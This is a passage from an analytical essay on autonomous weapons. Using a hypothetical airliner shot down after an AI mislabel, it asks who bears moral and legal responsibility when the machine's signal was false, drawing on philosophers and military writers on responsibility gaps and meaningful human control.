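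The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty remained open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts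 the rest.

The Red Cross also pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee in October. But in Geneva the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an attempt to put predictability and reliability back into the text.

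## Who is responsible when the signal was false?

Diplomats also dropped the requirement of traceability from the UN text. Traceability matters most after an attack has gone wrong, when people want to know who was responsible. Suppose a pilot on patrol sees the label "hostile" on a track beyond visual range. The pilot sends an IFF query and gets no reply. A controller knows of no friendly or civilian aircraft in the area, and the rules of engagement permit an attack. The pilot fires and destroys an airliner. Its transponder had failed, it had strayed from its route, and an AI model had mistaken its weather radar for an enemy fighter's radar.

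Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that people deserve blame only if they had control over what they did and knew what they were doing. Matthias (2004) writes in *The responsibility gap* that a person must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The pilot controlled the shot, since nobody forced it and the pilot could have held fire. But the pilot did not control the label or know that the target was an airliner.

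Ignorance is an excuse only if the person had no duty to know better. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light, unaware that this is forbidden. The driver is still responsible, because drivers have to know the rule. Pilots have similar duties, including the legal duty to verify a target, but this pilot carried them out. By the two conditions, the pilot is not to blame for the passengers' deaths.

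### Blame, explanation and guilt

A pilot who is not to blame may still have to explain the shot. Matthias notes that calling people responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that they are fitting targets of reactions such as resentment, censure or praise. The pilot can say what the display showed, which checks came back clear and why firing seemed right, but not why the model labelled an airliner "hostile", and perhaps nobody can. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. The most important reason the pilot could give the passengers' relatives would be the model's label.

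Legal guilt is a separate matter. The Galić judgment protects attackers who reasonably believed the target was a combatant. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a factual mistake rules out guilt if it leaves the person without the intent or knowledge the crime requires. A court would therefore be very unlikely to convict this pilot of a war crime. It might also acquit a careless pilot who deserved blame, because carelessness is not intent.

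A state can break the law even if none of its pilots is guilty of a crime. For example, the UN mission found that the United States did too little to verify the target in Minab, but that finding does not by itself identify a guilty person.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that people know how to divide responsibility for most machines. The manual describes what the device will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for the results of using it. If someone burns down a house while using a candle normally, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we call it an accident and society bears the cost.

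A vehicle that learns is harder to fit into this scheme. Suppose it photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it then drives into a hole, the technician's commands did not cause the fall. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had collected on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

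Matthias also gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and worried less about false alarms. Matthias points out that requiring an expert to confirm every diagnosis would limit the program to places that have an expert and so do not need it. Air forces have a similar problem, since AI identification is most useful where the pilot cannot identify the target. If the pilot must confirm the label anyway, there is someone to hold responsible but still no expert to check it.

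Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning during use. A classifier that engineers retrain between flights does not change during a flight, and somebody decided that the new version was ready. That person may be unable to predict individual errors but can test the classifier, restrict its use or refuse to release it.

Sparrow applies the problem to weapons by imagining an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks whom we should try for the crime. The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and once it learns from experience, they are no more responsible for its choices than parents are for those of their grown children. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less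 fair it is to punish the commander. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that such weapons are unethical because a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow recognised that a version of the responsibility problem remains when a person makes the final decision. Researchers were then developing displays on which AI would show pilots friend-or-foe icons and threat levels. He asked whether we could still hold a pilot responsible for acting on a false icon, but did not settle the question. A single destroyed airliner would not be enough for his principle to rule out such a display. He accepted that accidents happen in war, and objected to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible.

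### Who accepted the risk

Lauwaert and Oimann deny that losing control removes responsibility. They compare the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car at that moment, but knew the risk and chose to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon likewise knows, or should know, that it might kill civilians, even without knowing when or where.

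This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it does not show that the commander deserves blame. A surgeon who takes a known risk in a necessary operation may have done nothing wrong, even if the patient dies. Lauwaert and Oimann themselves treat a responsible person as a candidate for punishment who may not be punished. The commander has to answer for the decision to use the system, but whether they deserve blame depends on how reasonable that decision was.

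The commander could also have predicted roughly how many strikes would be wrong, although no pilot could tell which ones. Suppose that 95 per cent of the tracks labelled "hostile" on these patrols are enemies, that the commander accepted this figure, and that 100 pilots each fire at one such track. On average, five will hit something else. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Blaming only the five pilots would punish them for bad luck, because the other 95 did the same thing on the same evidence.

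Lauwaert and Oimann think most people would hold a soldier less responsible for killing the wrong person on a faulty drone's information than for doing so with a pistol, though not free of responsibility. If so, part of the responsibility may lie with whoever supplied the information or decided that soldiers should rely on it. In the airliner case, who is at fault depends on why the model made its mistake:

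- The squadron had circulated a warning that the software confused weather radars with the fighter's radar, and the pilot had not read it. The pilot is then at fault for trusting the label without good grounds, despite completing every check in the cockpit.
- The manufacturer had found the problem in tests and had not told the air force.
- The commander knew about the problem and still let pilots fire on the label near an airline route.
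- Nobody had recorded that type of weather radar before, although the testers had taken reasonable care to cover the equipment that airliners carry.

If only the last of these is true, perhaps nobody is to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap in responsibility can remain when nobody foresaw the result or should have foreseen it. The air force would still have to explain what happened, correct the software and decide what it owes the families.

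The first three could all be true at once. Lauwaert and Oimann call this the problem of many hands. Their example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was also at fault. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. If the officials' account of Minab is right, several people's lapses combined to cause that strike, so it is closer to a problem of many hands than to a responsibility gap.

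### The moral crumple zone

When many people have contributed to a disaster, the operator is often the easiest to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) describes how an operator who had little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense. This can happen by accident or on purpose. A column in The Observer cites the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots in an Air France crash and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car as examples.

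A policy of keeping a human in the loop could create such a zone, because it ensures that an identifiable person approved every strike, even if that person saw only a label and had 20 seconds to decide. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, told a British parliamentary committee in 2023 that human control is meaningful only if it is fair to blame the person who exercises it. Someone who clearly could not understand the AI's actions or intervene in them would be a "predesignated scapegoat". Blaming that person would also leave the real cause unknown and uncorrected.

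The risk depends partly on what the system does if the operator does nothing. Enemark distinguishes "green-light" systems, which cannot attack until the operator approves, from "red-light" systems, which attack within a set time unless the operator stops them. If a red-light system had destroyed the airliner, the pilot would have contributed only by failing to intervene. Blaming the pilot for that would be fair only if there had been a reason to intervene and enough time to do so.

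Elish's idea of a crumple zone applies only to operators who had little control. The Vincennes crew does not fit it well, even though the inquiry attributed the errors to them and cleared Aegis, because they had misread accurate data and they escaped formal blame. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less control, because the software supplied the false label and they had little time to question it. Blaming that crew alone would fit Elish's description well.

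### Tracking and tracing

People can use Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control to look for this mismatch between control and blame before anyone fires. The conditions build on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for what they do if it results from their own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons.

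Tracking is the requirement that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons. It extends the second part of this idea from a person's mind to a whole system, including the people in it. In the pilot's case, one obvious reason is that one should not kill airline passengers. A single failure to act on that reason does not settle whether the system meets the requirement, which also depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. The pilot would have held fire if the airliner's transponder had worked and replied, or if the controller had known about the airliner and given a warning. The system therefore responds to airliners that reply or that somebody knows about. But if the model treats unfamiliar weather radars as hostile, neither it nor the pilot can respond to the presence of an airliner that is silent and lost, so tracking fails in those cases.

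Tracing requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. The pilot expects to answer for the shot but knows little about how the model fails. An engineer may know a great deal about its failures but never have heard that pilots would use it near an airline route. The commander knows about the route and has perhaps seen a summary of the tests. If none of them understands all of this, the system fails the condition, even if the organisation has all the necessary knowledge between its members. An air force could correct this by teaching pilots how the model fails, or by requiring an officer who has studied the test results to approve the system's use for each patrol.

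Even when both conditions are met, a system can make a mistake for which nobody is guilty. An officer might study the tests carefully and approve the model for good reasons, but a signal that nobody could have anticipated might then cause it to make an error. Investigators could trace the shot to that officer, who would have to explain the approval but might deserve no blame.

### What a fighter pilot would keep for people

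*Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026) considers what operators need in order to carry this responsibility. Major James Hurley is an F-15 instructor pilot who writes mainly about the uncrewed aircraft that the U.S. Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. He dislikes the popular phrase "human-machine teaming" because it suggests that people and machines share responsibility. He prefers to say that machines augment people, who remain solely responsible.

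Hurley argues that an operator's moral agency depends on three variables. The first is how well people understand the system, which they learn by helping to develop and test it and then by flying with it. Hurley therefore objects to Air Force plans to train with the uncrewed aircraft mostly in simulators. The second is the system's complexity. More capable sensors and software can achieve more in battle but also give operators more to misinterpret, so Hurley wants each report to include a confidence estimate, the kind of sensor, and where and when it collected the data. The third is the operating conditions, which include the weather, the rules of engagement, the enemy's forces and the political situation. Hurley thinks people have to interpret these because no program can capture everything that matters about them.

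Such a report might have helped the pilot who shot down the airliner. It could have shown that the identification rested on one radio signal, which would have been a reason to wait for another sensor or fly closer.

Hurley suggests that planners could let an uncrewed aircraft supply sensor data for an identification, but that only people could declare a target hostile and clear the aircraft to fire. Before the aircraft could release a weapon, a person would have to confirm that the target had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it would not necessarily have saved the airliner, because a person declared that target hostile too, based on a false label and a missing reply.

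Hurley also worries about moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow events that violate a person's deeply held moral beliefs. Operators may feel responsible for the actions of machines that do work once reserved for people capable of ethical reasoning. An inquiry that clears the pilot may not relieve this distress, because the pilot still pressed the switch and the passengers still died. Commanders who delegate too much to software could therefore harm their own operators as well as the people those operators attack. Hurley gives no figures for how often this happens.

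Part of his case is weak because it relies on the claim that language models cannot use context or clarification to resolve ambiguity as people do. Current models often use both. His claim that machines cannot bear accountability does not depend on how capable they are.

Hurley holds that people remain responsible however many layers of software separate them from the weapon, but he also says that poor design and testing place an ethical burden on operators that is not theirs. If an operator cannot understand the system or judge the conditions, holding them responsible creates the crumple zone that Elish describes. Hurley's three variables are therefore most useful as conditions that a military must meet before it can fairly hold an operator responsible.

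### Whether operators can still act as moral agents

Hurley thinks good design and training can preserve the operator's judgment, but the political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts it. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she argues that moral agency requires people to see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee what may happen, and make the decision their own. She argues that AI-enabled weapons undermine these conditions even when a person gives the final approval.

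Schwarz describes three limits. People working with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. They also know too little about how the system reached its recommendation. She contrasts this with a commander whose order would put people with darker skin at greater risk. A subordinate who knows the commander's background and prejudices may recognise the problem and object, but a similar bias in a model's training data may be invisible. Finally, the machine works so fast that a person may not realise in time that it needs stopping.

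The experimental evidence for the first limit is mixed: Schwarz writes that studies have consistently found uncritical trust in computers, but some later military experiments did not. The other two limits do not depend on trust. Even a suspicious pilot cannot examine evidence that the display leaves out, or complete a check that takes longer than the time available.

If Schwarz is right about the operator, we have more reason to blame the people who chose the system, the pace of attacks and the information on the screen. They usually had time to deliberate. Schwarz might reply that they also work within institutions that value speed and efficiency, and that responsibility becomes harder to take as more people and machines share in a decision. But they still have a duty even when these conditions make it harder to fulfil.

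Brain-computer triggers, which so far exist only as proposals, could make it unclear whether the person has acted at all. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, describes two designs for a remotely controlled gun. In one, the soldier identifies a target and imagines pressing a button, and a computer turns the brain signal into a command to fire. This is a deliberate act, much like pressing a real button, and Koecke considers it lawful. In the other, the soldier watches a rapid series of images, and the gun fires when the computer detects the brain's response to a target, which comes before the soldier is aware of it. The soldier can disconnect from the system at any time but cannot veto a particular shot. In a 2017 study of this kind of recognition, people had to pick out armed figures and spare unarmed ones, and median error rates ranged from 5 to 12 per cent. Koecke concludes that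 the second design would be unlawful because the soldier could not supervise the decision, but leaves open who would be criminally accountable for a wrongful death. The soldier did choose to connect to the gun, much as the driver with epilepsy chose to drive but did not choose to hit the cyclist.
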